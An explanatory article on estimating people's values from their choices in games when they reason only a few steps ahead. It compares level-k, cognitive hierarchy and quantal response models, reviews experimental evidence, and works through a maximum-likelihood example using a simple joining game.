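# Inferring human values from strategic behaviour when people reason only a few steps ahead

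## Why a choice in a game does not reveal what a person wants

Inferring values from strategic behaviour means working out what people want from how they act when the result depends on several people's choices. Game theorists call any such situation a game, whether the players are bidders at an auction, firms choosing prices or two drivers who want the same gap in traffic. Economists want to estimate people's values because they can use the estimates to predict behaviour under rules nobody has tried, such as a new auction format. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2022), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, name artificial intelligence as another field with a growing use for such estimates.

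If someone picks tea over coffee at the same price, they presumably like tea better. Economists call this revealed preference, and the inference is safe enough when the chooser knows what each option will bring. In a game, nobody fully knows that, because the result also depends on what someone else does. A driver who waits at a junction may be in no hurry, or may be late for work but sure that the other car won't stop.

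The payoff of an outcome is what that outcome is worth to a player. Experiments usually have a monetary payoff, which is the cash the experimenter hands over. A player's utility is how much he or she values the result, and it can differ from the monetary payoff because people may dislike risk or care what the other players get. An analyst typically sees the money and wants to know the utility.

A player's belief is the probability they assign to each action of the other players. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by these probabilities, and the player's best response to that belief is the action with the highest expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone best responds to what the others actually do. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*,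 describe it as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which players choose sensibly given what they expect and their expectations are also correct. It is much harder for people to have correct expectations than to choose sensibly given the expectations they have.

### The same prize, alone and with others

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compares choices made alone with choices made with other people. Participants faced four blocks of ten decisions between a safe amount, which rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50, and a risky option that paid either €15 or nothing. In one block, the risky payoff depended on a simulated die, with four of the six faces winning. In the other three, the risky option paid €15 only if enough members of the participant's group also chose it. Participants learned no results until they had made all forty decisions.

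In the Frankfurt groups of four, participants chose the die over the safe amount in an average of 5.04 of the ten decisions. They chose the risky group option in 6.18 decisions when it needed one of the three other members to choose it too, 4.41 when it needed two and 3.25 when it needed all three. Almost everyone switched only once, from risky to safe, as the safe amount rose, so these counts can be converted into the largest safe amount a participant would pass up. On average, that was about €7.60 for the die, €9.30 for the easiest group task and €4.90 for the hardest.

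The prize was €15 throughout. An analyst who saw only the last block, and took it for a choice that involved no one else, would conclude that these people were extremely timid or did not much want the money. The likelier explanation is that they doubted the others, though people might also dislike having their fate depend on someone else, whatever the odds. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, tried to separate these two explanations by comparing lotteries with two-player games that offered the same possible payoffs. One game was a stag hunt, in which both players do best if both take the riskier action. The median participant neither liked nor disliked uncertainty that came from another person, but was pessimistic about getting the better outcome. This supports doubt as the explanation for the typical person, but not for everyone, because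 individuals differed a good deal.

The doubts were also inaccurate. Heinemann and colleagues used each person's lottery choices to allow for dislike of risk, then estimated the chance of success that person had assumed. Most participants put the chance too low when the task needed a third of the others to join in, and too high when it needed two thirds or all of them. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimates by assuming that people are always slightly too pessimistic.

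### The joining game

The joining game is a simple two-player version of this situation. Each player either takes a guaranteed 6 or joins. A player who joins gets x if the other player also joins, and 0 otherwise.

| | The other joins | The other takes the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Player joins | x | 0 |
| Player takes the safe option | 6 | 6 |

Let x be the value of a successful joint venture to the player, which the analyst does not know, and let B be the probability the player assigns to the other joining. A player who joins gets x if the other also joins and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff of joining is Bx. A player who best responds joins when Bx is greater than 6.

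A player with x = 10 who is fairly confident that the other will join (B = 0.8) has an expected payoff of 8 from joining, and so joins. A second player has x = 16 but thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out (B = 0.5). This player's expected payoff is also 8, so they join too. The second player values success 60% more than the first, but their choices don't show the difference. Observing more choices doesn't help while x and B stay the same, because each choice depends on the same expected payoff.

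The difference matters once circumstances change. Suppose the other player is now guaranteed to join, and the safe payment rises to 12. The first player compares 10 with 12 and takes the safe option, while the second compares 16 with 12 and joins. An analyst who had settled on the wrong pair of numbers would predict the new behaviour incorrectly, despite having fitted the old behaviour perfectly.

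Equilibrium theory can only partly supply the missing B. If x is above 6 for both players, each does best by joining if the other joins and staying out if the other stays out. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria in which everyone's beliefs are correct. Heinemann and colleagues make the same point about their own game, where theory alone could not predict which outcome to expect.

### How many steps ahead people think

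Some games have a single equilibrium, so a player could in principle work out what everybody will do. The best-known test of whether people manage this is Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In each session, 15 to 18 students sat far apart in a classroom, and each wrote down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a given fraction of the average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time, and tied winners split the prize. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after every round. The fraction was two-thirds in four of the sessions, which had 67 students in total.

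The only equilibrium is for everyone to write zero. If some players wrote positive numbers, two-thirds of the average would be lower than the highest number, so whoever wrote the highest would have a better chance of winning with a lower one. This is true however small the positive numbers are.

None of the 67 students chose zero in the first round, and their average was 36.73. Only 6% chose numbers below 10, and 10% chose numbers above 67, which can't be right whatever the others do, since two-thirds of 100 is less than 67. A student who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average about 50, should guess two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A student who expects everyone else to reason like that should guess about 22, and one more step gives about 15. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22 (Nagel drew the bands at 30 to 37 and 20 to 25), with few between the two bands. At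 most a tenth went three or more steps. When Nagel changed the fraction to one half, the clusters moved down to the numbers that the same steps give for that fraction.

The winning guess in the two-thirds sessions would have been about 25. A student who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would have lost to classmates who thought two steps ahead. It would be odd to call those classmates irrational, since they had a better idea of what the others would guess.

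Guesses fell from round to round, and by the fourth the median was between 3 and 10, depending on the session. Nagel found no sign that the students were learning to reason more deeply. The most common guess stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average throughout, so the students were repeating much the same reasoning from a lower starting point.

Economists turned this pattern into the level-k model. It begins with a level-0 player, who does not reason about the others. The analyst has to assume how this player behaves, and this assumption is called the level-0 rule. Usually the player is assumed to pick at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. The number of steps is the player's reasoning depth. Crawford and colleagues, surveying the experiments, put most people at one to three steps.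 They suspect that level-0 players hardly exist outside the minds of level-1 players. They think people stop early mainly because they expect others to, not because the next step is too hard, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

One guess per person is weak evidence of how that person reasoned. Somebody might also arrive at 22 by ruling out everything above 67, then guessing two-thirds of the middle of what remains. Crawford and colleagues therefore rely on a later experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which 88 people each played 16 different two-person guessing games without seeing any results between games. Of these, 43 matched the exact guesses of a single rule in at least seven games: 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. The match was too close for the 35 people at levels 1 to 3 to have been confused, generous or spiteful. They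 were trying to earn as much as they could, and they departed from equilibrium because of what they believed about their partners. The other 45 participants fit the rules less closely, and a stricter statistical test left 33 of the 88 unclassified.

In the joining game, B depends on a player's reasoning depth. If level-0 players toss a coin, a level-1 player has B = 0.5 and joins only when x is above 12. A level-2 player who assumes that the partner has the same x expects a level-1 partner to follow this rule, so B is 1 when x is above 12 and 0 when it is below. With x = 16, joining has an expected payoff of 8 for the level-1 player and 16 for the level-2 player, although both want the same thing.

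People also make mistakes because they misread a table, lose interest or change their minds, and they do so more often when a mistake would lower their payoff only slightly. This is usually modelled as quantal response, in which a player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The precision, λ, measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At zero the player chooses at random, and at a large value the player almost always chooses the best response. If everyone responds this way and correctly allows for the noise in others' choices, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. Noise alone does not explain the guessing game, however. Crawford and colleagues point out that no reasonable pattern of errors around an equilibrium would make guesses cluster at separate points such as 33 and 22.

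The analyst therefore has three unknowns to infer from each choice: the player's payoffs, the depth of reasoning behind the player's beliefs, and the noise in the player's choices. Different combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. Someone who joins seven times out of ten may see joining as barely better than the safe 6 and choose carefully, or may see it as much better and choose carelessly.

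### What goes wrong when an analyst assumes equilibrium

Most studies that infer preferences from games assume that the players are in equilibrium. Each player's beliefs then match the other players' observed behaviour, so they don't have to be estimated. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. Crawford and colleagues accept that people with enough experience of similar games tend strongly towards equilibrium, and that in simple games shallow reasoning often leads to the same action as equilibrium reasoning. The assumption is weakest for new games and for familiar games whose conditions keep changing.

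When a player's beliefs are wrong but an analyst assumes they are right, the analyst infers the wrong payoffs. Suppose that 80% of people in the joining game join, and that an analyst knows joining has an expected payoff of 8 for a certain player. Equilibrium requires B = 0.8, so the analyst concludes that x = 10. If the player in fact thought the odds were even, then B = 0.5 and x = 16, and the analyst has mistaken the player's doubt that others would join for a weaker desire to join.

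Large companies can be misread in the same way. Xie (2018), in *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium*, studied how many of their restaurants KFC and McDonald's kept open at night in different parts of China. Xie estimated KFC's beliefs from the data and found that, in high-income areas, the company expected McDonald's to keep shorter hours than it did. KFC also tended to stay open longer when it expected McDonald's to do so, but this second finding was no longer statistically significant when Xie imposed equilibrium. KFC was reacting to the hours it expected, while the equilibrium analysis compared its decisions with the hours McDonald's actually kept, so KFC seemed not to react where the two differed. In the published version, *Inference in Games Without Equilibrium Restriction*, Xie (2022) found that imposing equilibrium reduced the estimated effect by more than half. A regulator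 deciding whether to lift limits on opening hours would want to know how strongly one chain follows the other, and the equilibrium estimate would have been badly wrong.

The mistake can even reverse what a person seems to want. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes a car that wants to move into a lane where another car is driving. Each driver misjudges which lane the other is aiming for, so both hold back and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's aims can only conclude that both are happy where they are, even though at least one is trying to change lanes. (The "levels" in the title refer to what the observer tries to infer, not to level-k reasoning.) The drivers are wrong about each other's goals, which can happen however deeply they reason.

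The traffic scene is a constructed example, and nobody can look up the true payoffs in the KFC case. Chui and colleagues knew the true payoffs in the games they analysed, so they could check their inferences. Their participants had not played the games before. Of the models they compared, Nash equilibrium was the worst at both predicting what people did and recovering how much those people valued the outcomes.

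## Choosing a model of how people reason about each other

An analyst who stops assuming equilibrium needs another model of strategic behaviour. Any such model must specify what players believe about each other and how those beliefs lead to choices, including mistaken ones. The main candidates differ on both points, and the differences are easiest to see in a single game.

The game below comes from *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008). Students at Caltech and UCLA played 17 games, including this one, with a new random partner for each game. Both players see the same table, which gives a player's own payoff in cents.

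| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 40.3 |
| Player chooses B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 56.3 |
| Player chooses C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 49.0 |

Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which one player chooses A and the other B, but two strangers looking at the same table can't settle who chooses which. Of the students, 17% chose A, 20% chose B and 63% chose C.

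### Limited depth: level-k and cognitive hierarchy

If a_k is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for best response, the level-k model is:

$$a_k = BR(a_{k-1})$$

If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player compares the averages in the last column and picks B. A level-2 player expects B and picks A, which earns 59. A level-3 player expects A and picks B, and higher levels keep alternating between A and B, so no player above level 0 picks C.

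Taken literally, the model implies that nobody above level 0 ever chooses C, so analysts add errors. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) tests a version in which players at levels 1 and 2 have a fixed probability of picking one of the other actions at random. Players in this version don't allow for each other's errors when forming beliefs. A mistake that costs one cent is also as likely as one that costs fifty, which is hard to believe.

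The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changes the beliefs. Each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people at level k, f(k), follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and g gives the share that a level-k player believes to be at level h:

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^{k}}{k!} \qquad\qquad g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{f(0)+f(1)+\dots+f(k-1)}$$

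Players therefore know the relative numbers of players at each level below them, but don't imagine that anyone else reasons as far as they do. Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games, and suggested using 1.5 for other games.

With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player in the game above thinks that 40% of people choose at random and 60% are at level 1, and still picks A. Everyone at level 3 or higher picks B. Only level-0 players ever choose C. They make up 22% of the population and choose it a third of the time, so the model predicts that about 7% of people will choose C. Everyone above level 0 responds perfectly to their beliefs, so the model has no other source of noise.

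### Noisy choice: quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey, who introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995, kept correct beliefs and gave up perfect responses. In the usual logit version, the probability of an action depends on its expected payoff U and on the precision λ:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda U(b)}}$$

The sum runs over all the player's actions. The expected payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others follow the same formula, so solving for a QRE means finding probabilities that the formula returns when they are used to calculate the expected payoffs. In the students' game, Rogers and colleagues got the best fit with λ = 1.05, which gives 11% for A, 25% for B and 64% for C. Against opponents who choose in those proportions, A earns 48.6 cents on average, B 49.4 and C 50.3. The formula converts C's advantage of 0.9 cents over B into odds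 of about 2.5 to 1, matching the 64 to 25 ratio that the players expected.

The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. A λ of 1.05 with payoffs in cents is equivalent to 105 with payoffs in dollars, so analysts need to convert estimates to a common unit before comparing studies. A game can also have several QREs, in which case analysts usually take the one they reach by starting from random choice at λ = 0 and following the solution as λ rises.

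### Models with both

Stahl and Wilson combined the two ideas in 1994, in what Wright and Leyton-Brown call the quantal level-k model. It has levels 0, 1 and 2. Level-1 players respond noisily to random play, and level-2 players respond noisily to what they think level-1 players do, though they can be wrong about how precise level-1 players are. The model has five parameters: two for the shares of the levels, two for the precisions of levels 1 and 2, and one for the precision that level-2 players attribute to level 1.

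The quantal cognitive hierarchy needs only two, λ and τ. Every level above 0 has the same precision, and players know both that precision and the relative sizes of the levels below them. If QR stands for the logit formula applied to a belief, the choice probabilities at level k are:

$$P_k = QR\left(\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} g_k(h)\,P_h\,;\ \lambda\right)$$

Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest λ = 0.20 per cent and τ = 1.12 as starting values for a new application. The table shows the prediction these values give for the students' game, alongside the other predictions.

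| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 1 with noise (λ = 0.20) | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy (λ = 0.20, τ = 1.12) | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| QRE (λ = 1.05) | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| Students' choices | 17% | 20% | 63% |

QRE has an advantage here because its λ was fitted to this game, while the hierarchy's parameters were fitted to a large pool of games. The noise-free cognitive hierarchy was also fitted to this game and still failed. The best value of τ that Rogers and colleagues found for it was zero, at which everyone chooses at random.

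The ranking reversed in another of their games, a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Each player had two actions, but Rogers and colleagues listed one of them twice, and a match on the unduplicated action paid extra. The player who wanted a match chose the unduplicated action 78% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy gave 73% at its best fit, and QRE gave only 51%. Logit noise in QRE gives each copy of an action a separate chance of being chosen by mistake, so the model assigns the duplicated action extra choices that the students did not make.

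### How the two families connect

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* that noisy level-k players do not, in general, reach QRE by reasoning more steps ahead. Rogers and colleagues found a different way to connect the two models, which starts by giving each player their own λ.

In heterogeneous QRE, people differ in their precision, λ, and everybody knows its true distribution. If all players have the same λ, this is ordinary QRE. In the truncated version, each player believes that nobody's precision exceeds an upper bound, which rises with the player's own precision. Players know the relative frequencies of the people below their bound. If λ takes only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and each player recognises only people with lower values, a player at kγ has the same kind of belief as a level-k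 player in the cognitive hierarchy. As γ grows, everyone above zero comes closer to a perfect best response, and in the limit the model becomes the cognitive hierarchy.

The families of models differ on whether people underestimate each other, which an analyst could hope to measure. Rogers and colleagues found that the models fitted about equally well in most of the 17 games. They also found significant evidence that people differed from each other and, in some of the games, underestimated others.

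### What a player does without reasoning about others

The usual level-0 rule, uniform random choice, is convenient because it works in any game, but it means that level-0 players would happily pick an action that is terrible for everybody. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for something better. They considered rules that a player could follow without asking what the others are trying to achieve:

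- Choose the action with the highest possible payoff. In the students' game this is B, which can pay 91.
- Choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. This is C, which never pays less than 43.
- Choose the action that can lead to the most equal payoffs. Every action in this game can give both players the same amount, so the rule is no help.
- Choose the action that would be best if the other player did the same. This is C again, at 53.
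- Choose an action that can lead to the highest joint total. This is A or B, which together pay 150.
- Choose the action with the smallest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a player got and what the best response would have paid. This is B.

A cautious level-0 player therefore picks C. A level-1 player who expects C also picks C, as does every higher level. Changing only the level-0 player, from random to cautious, raises the cognitive hierarchy model's prediction for C from 7% to 100%.

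People presumably follow different rules, so Wright and Leyton-Brown gave each rule r a weight w. They set r(a) to zero for actions that the rule does not recommend, and shared a total of one among those it does:

$$P_0(a)\ \propto\ w_0+\sum_{r} w_r\, r(a)$$

The term w₀ gives some weight to uniform choice, in which every action is equally likely, and the model ignores a rule in any game where that rule recommends every action. The best simple version used four rules: highest payoff, safest payoff, fairness and the best matching action. Of these, fairness had by far the largest weight, followed by highest payoff, though nearly half of the total weight stayed on uniform choice. Adding a rule based on joint total payoff or regret made predictions for new games worse.

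The four rules improved all three models: level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and the quantal cognitive hierarchy. The two weaker models improved most, which narrowed the gap between the three considerably. Much of the models' apparent disagreement about how people reason came from a mistaken assumption they shared about where that reasoning starts.

The estimated share of level-0 players was 37% whether they were assumed to choose uniformly at random or to follow the four rules. When Wright and Leyton-Brown let these players also consider the size of the payoffs, predictions improved a little more and the share rose to 65%. The same behaviour can count as strategic thought under one model and as a simple rule of thumb under another, so an estimate of reasoning depth means little unless the level-0 rule is reported with it.

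Direct evidence on the level-0 rule is thin and mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe two experiments. In one, by Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman, players of the guessing game had to make a quick first choice, and those choices were close to uniform. In the other, by Burchardi and Penczynski, teammates sent each other written arguments, and the level-0 choices were clearly not uniform. The people who reasoned further also had a fairly accurate idea of what level-0 players would do. Rules based only on payoffs can't fully explain level-0 play, because how a game is presented also seems to matter. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden compared three games in which every action was strategically equivalent to every other, and rejected the idea that one level-0 rule and one mix of levels could explain all three.

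The choice of level-0 rule directly affects the values an analyst infers. In the joining game, where a player takes a safe 6 or hopes for x, a level-0 player who tosses a coin reveals nothing about x, but one who goes for the highest possible payoff joins only if x is above 6, so their choice shows whether x is above 6. Level-1 players who expect others to toss a coin join only if x is above 12. If they instead expect others to go for the highest payoff, and assume that others have the same x, they join whenever x is above 6. An analyst who sees a level-1 player join could therefore put the minimum value of success at 12 or at 6, depending on the assumed level-0 rule, even though there may be no actual level-0 players.

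### Which models predict first choices best

Wright and Leyton-Brown made the broadest comparison of the standard models, using 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier experiments. They fitted each model on some of the games and scored it on the others by the probability it gave to the choices people made. Holding games out matters because, within a dataset, a model's rank on the games used to fit it matched its rank on the held-out games only 45% of the time.

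Nash equilibrium predicted participants' choices badly. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one participant chose, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to mix in random choice before they could score the equilibrium predictions. The mixture that predicted best was well over half random choice.

Quantal level-k, which combines limited depth of reasoning with noise, was the best of the existing models overall. Among models with only one of these features, QRE and a related noise model beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in five of the datasets and did worse in five others, including the pooled one. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried 29 variants. The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy beat the original five-parameter model, assigning roughly 65 times as much probability to the held-out choices. A few variants with seven or more parameters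 scored higher on average, but their scores varied much more from one split of the games to the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model for first-time play.

Their estimates also disagree with the advice to set τ at 1.5. They put τ between 0.70 and 0.76 for the noise-free cognitive hierarchy and at 1.12 for the quantal version. A τ of 1.12 makes a third of the population level 0, which is hard to reconcile with Crawford and colleagues' suspicion that level-0 players hardly exist. Part of that third may be an artefact, since a model with the wrong level-0 rule can attribute behaviour it fails to explain to random players. The ten datasets also leave out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games, in which many people matched the exact guesses of levels 1 to 3, because 200 to 800 actions per player were too many for the calculations. Most of the remaining games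 have three actions, too few to distinguish many levels. Still, the estimated depth was even lower in the four largest games.

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) tested models on the easier task of predicting the most common action in a three-by-three game. Their first 86 games came from six of the same ten experiments, so the results for these games are not independent evidence. Plain level 1 predicted the most common action in 72% of them, compared with 42% for a random pick from the equilibrium actions. Allowing for higher levels did not improve accuracy, because the best-fitting cognitive hierarchy model made the same predictions as level 1.

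Fudenberg and Liang then looked at games where a machine-learning model predicted people's choices correctly and the level-1 model did not. In these games, people had avoided the level-1 action and chosen one that paid almost as much on average but with less variation. They therefore let players value a payoff of u dollars at u^α, where an α below 1 means dislike of risk, and accuracy rose to 79%. This matters for inferring values because the improvement came from changing the model's assumption about what people want, while still assuming that they reason only one step ahead. Fudenberg and Liang add that risk aversion is only one way to interpret α.

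The same model did even better in 200 games with random payoffs, at 92%. To find its limits, Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to produce games in which people would depart from the model, and its accuracy in those games fell to 38%, barely above guessing. In one of them, the second action has the higher average payoff, 57 against 55, and players at every level from 1 upwards would choose it. Yet 72% of people chose the first action, which gives both players 90 if both choose it. A rule that predicts people will choose the equilibrium that is better for both players than any other, if there is one, was right in 65% of the designed games. A hybrid that picked between the two rules based on features of the game was right in 79% of all the games, compared with 68% for risk-averse level 1 and 56% for the equilibrium rule.

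How models rank therefore depends partly on which games were tested. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by generating 2,416 two-by-two games that covered every ordering of the payoffs for which there is an equilibrium where neither player randomises. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people online, who got no feedback between games. They also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs. They then gave each model a "completeness" score, which is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieved.

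Nash equilibrium reached 22% completeness. A level-1 model with quantal response and risk aversion reached 82%, using the same parameters for every game. Zhu and colleagues then let a neural network set some of the parameters separately for each game. Completeness rose to 96% when everyone was fixed at level 2 but precision and beliefs about other people's precision could vary. Also letting the depth of reasoning vary added one more percentage point. In these small games, the standard model fell short mainly because people choose more carefully in some games than in others.

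People's choices were less precise in games that Zhu and colleagues classed as complex, for instance because the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning to find or the options involve awkward trade-offs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer over the complex ones and felt less sure of their answers, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). An analyst who uses the same λ for easy and hard games is likely to mistake confusion in the hard ones for weak preferences.

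Both large studies also suggest that people expect others' choices to be noisier than their own. Zhu and colleagues estimated that players' own precision averaged 9.28, while the precision they attributed to others averaged 1.09. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that level-2 players in the quantal level-k model treated level-1 players as about a third as precise as they really were. Another explanation they offer is that level-2 players expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents, which would look much the same.

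### Which model suits which setting

The quantal cognitive hierarchy is a sensible default for the first play of an unfamiliar game. It should have a level-0 rule that responds to payoffs, some allowance for risk aversion and, if the data cover enough games, a precision that varies with the games' difficulty. A model that predicts choices well can still infer the wrong payoffs, but one that can't predict them is a poor starting point. When one outcome is plainly best for both players, as in the designed game above, people may simply recognise the equilibrium, so the default needs checking against a model that assumes equilibrium play.

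Pure level-k and the noise-free cognitive hierarchy work best when a game leads people to think in steps and each step leads to a different action, as in Nagel's guessing game. QRE works better when people's responses to a change in payoffs reinforce each other. Rogers and colleagues give the example of the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each name an amount, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a bonus. Nash equilibrium predicts the same answer for any bonus, but people name lower amounts when the bonus is larger. In QRE, a larger bonus means that naming the higher amount costs more, so people name high amounts less often, which gives everyone else a reason to go lower.

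QRE and other equilibrium models should also fit players better as they gain experience, since players who see results can correct their beliefs. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept this possibility, but mention evidence of groups that kept playing and did not converge. Nagel's students also kept to about two steps of reasoning in later rounds, so a level-k model with the last round's average as its level-0 rule may keep predicting well for a while.

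The cognitive hierarchy also becomes hard to compute with many players, and QRE with many actions. Most of the evidence comes from two people choosing at the same time, but bargaining and many other interactions happen in turns. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) tested a model that combines limited depth with noise. The tests covered market-entry games, guessing games, bargaining and the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The model ranked best overall at predicting behaviour it had not been fitted to, so the case for combining depth with noise extends at least some way beyond simultaneous choices.

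## Estimating payoffs, reasoning depth and noise together

After choosing a model, the analyst still needs numbers for the payoffs, the share of people at each level of reasoning and how noisy their choices are. Most researchers fix some of these in advance. Experimenters who know what they paid people estimate only the reasoning and the noise, while economists who study auctions usually assume equilibrium and estimate only the payoffs. Chui and colleagues estimated all three at once by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the numbers that make the observed choices most probable.

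### Building the likelihood

The analyst begins by writing down utility with the unknown part left in. In the games that Chui and colleagues analysed, each outcome brings a player q units of a good and a payment m:

$$u = vq + m$$

Here v is the unknown value of one unit, assumed to be the same for everybody. In the joining game, x corresponds to v, and the safe 6 is a payment.

The payments matter because logit choice probabilities depend only on the product of λ and utility. If every payoff were a multiple of v, doubling v and halving λ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A payment of known size removes this ambiguity. When Chui and colleagues left the payments out, the estimate from their best model for a good worth 5 was about 54.

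The analyst next computes each level's choice probabilities, from level 0 upwards, for trial values of the unknowns. A new trial value of v changes what level-1 players do, and therefore what level-2 players expect, so the analyst has to recompute the whole chain each time.

Level-0 rules based on payoffs cause a practical problem here. Under a rule such as "choose the action with the highest possible payoff", a player switches abruptly from one action to another as v passes some threshold. The likelihood then jumps, and a computer search that works by following slopes gets lost. On simulated data, Chui and colleagues found that such searches often stopped at values with a lower likelihood than the true ones. They therefore made the rules noisy too. If b stands for the other player's action and λ₀ for the precision of level-0 players, the highest-payoff rule becomes:

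$$P^{\max}(a)=\frac{\exp\left[\lambda_0 \max_b u(a,b)\right]}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left[\lambda_0 \max_b u(a',b)\right]}$$

The analyst then mixes over the levels, because nobody can see which level a person is at. Let f(k) be the share of people at level k, and let P_k(a_ig) be the probability that a level-k player takes the action that person i took in game g. If each person stays at one level in every game, the log-likelihood is:

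$$\log L_{\text{fixed}}=\sum_i \log\left[\sum_k f(k)\prod_g P_k(a_{ig})\right]$$

If each person's level is drawn afresh for every game, it is:

$$\log L_{\text{redrawn}}=\sum_i\sum_g \log\left[\sum_k f(k)\,P_k(a_{ig})\right]$$

Suppose that half the population is level 1 and half level 2, and that in each of two games level-1 players choose action A with probability 0.9 and level-2 players with probability 0.1. If each person keeps the same level in both games, the probability that someone chooses A both times is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. If levels are redrawn for each game, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The fixed-level formula therefore fits better when people's choices are correlated across games. It also requires a record of what each person did in every game, so an analyst who has only the totals for each game has to use the redrawn-level formula.

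Chui and colleagues give both formulas but appear to have swapped the descriptions, so the one with the product is labelled as the one for changing levels. They used the product formula for their reported estimates. On simulated data, it was more numerically stable than the other formula and gave similar values.

### Fitting the model and checking it

A computer searches for the values of v, λ, the level shares and the level-0 weights that give the highest likelihood. Starting the search from several places helps, because the likelihood can have more than one peak. Every action also needs a probability above zero, because a single observed choice that the model rules out would make the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. Chui and colleagues avoided this problem in their Nash equilibrium estimates by using quantal response with a very high λ of 100.

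With the estimates in hand, the analyst can work out how likely each person is to be at each level:

$$\Pr(k\mid a_i)=\frac{f(k)\prod_g P_k(a_{ig})}{\sum_h f(h)\prod_g P_h(a_{ig})}$$

In the example above, somebody who chose A twice is 99% likely to be level 1. Real games rarely separate people so clearly. Chui and colleagues ran some sessions with games they had selected to make neighbouring levels behave differently, so that they could try to estimate each participant's parameters. They found that they could not feasibly do so when λ was realistically small, because noise hid the differences between levels.

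To test the estimation procedure, the analyst invents parameters, simulates choices from the model for the same games and number of people, and checks whether the procedure recovers those parameters. Failure suggests a bad search or too little data. Because success shows only that the method works if the model is right, the analyst also needs to predict choices in games left out of the fitting. Chui and colleagues fitted their models to 12 of their 24 games and predicted average earnings in the other 12. A model can predict those earnings well only if it gets both the value and the behaviour about right.

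### Three answers from one number

Suppose that 73% of a large group join in the joining game. With two actions, the logit formula makes the log-odds of joining equal to λ times the difference in expected payoff:

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1=\lambda\,(Bx-6)$$

If the analyst knows from other games that λ = 0.5, then Bx − 6 = 2 and Bx = 8. The value of x now depends on where B comes from.

- **Everyone is level 1.** They expect a coin toss, so B = 0.5 and x = 8 / 0.5 = 16.
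- **Everyone is level 2.** They expect a level-1 partner with the same x and λ, so B = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(0.5x − 6))). The analyst needs an x for which B times x is 8. At x = 13.5, a level-1 player expects 6.75 from joining, which is 0.75 more than the safe payment. Multiplying by λ gives 0.375, so B = 0.593, and 0.593 × 13.5 = 8.0.
- **The group is in a QRE.** Beliefs match behaviour, so B = 0.731 (the share that gives log-odds of exactly 1) and x = 8 / 0.731 = 10.9.

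All three fit the observed 73% perfectly. They make different predictions if the partner is certain to join and the safe payment rises to 12, because joining then depends on x alone.

| | B | x | Predicted share joining after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.50 | 16 | 88% |
| Level 2 | 0.59 | 13.5 | 68% |
| QRE | 0.73 | 10.9 | 37% |

A group containing both level-1 and level-2 players would give a value between 13.5 and 16.

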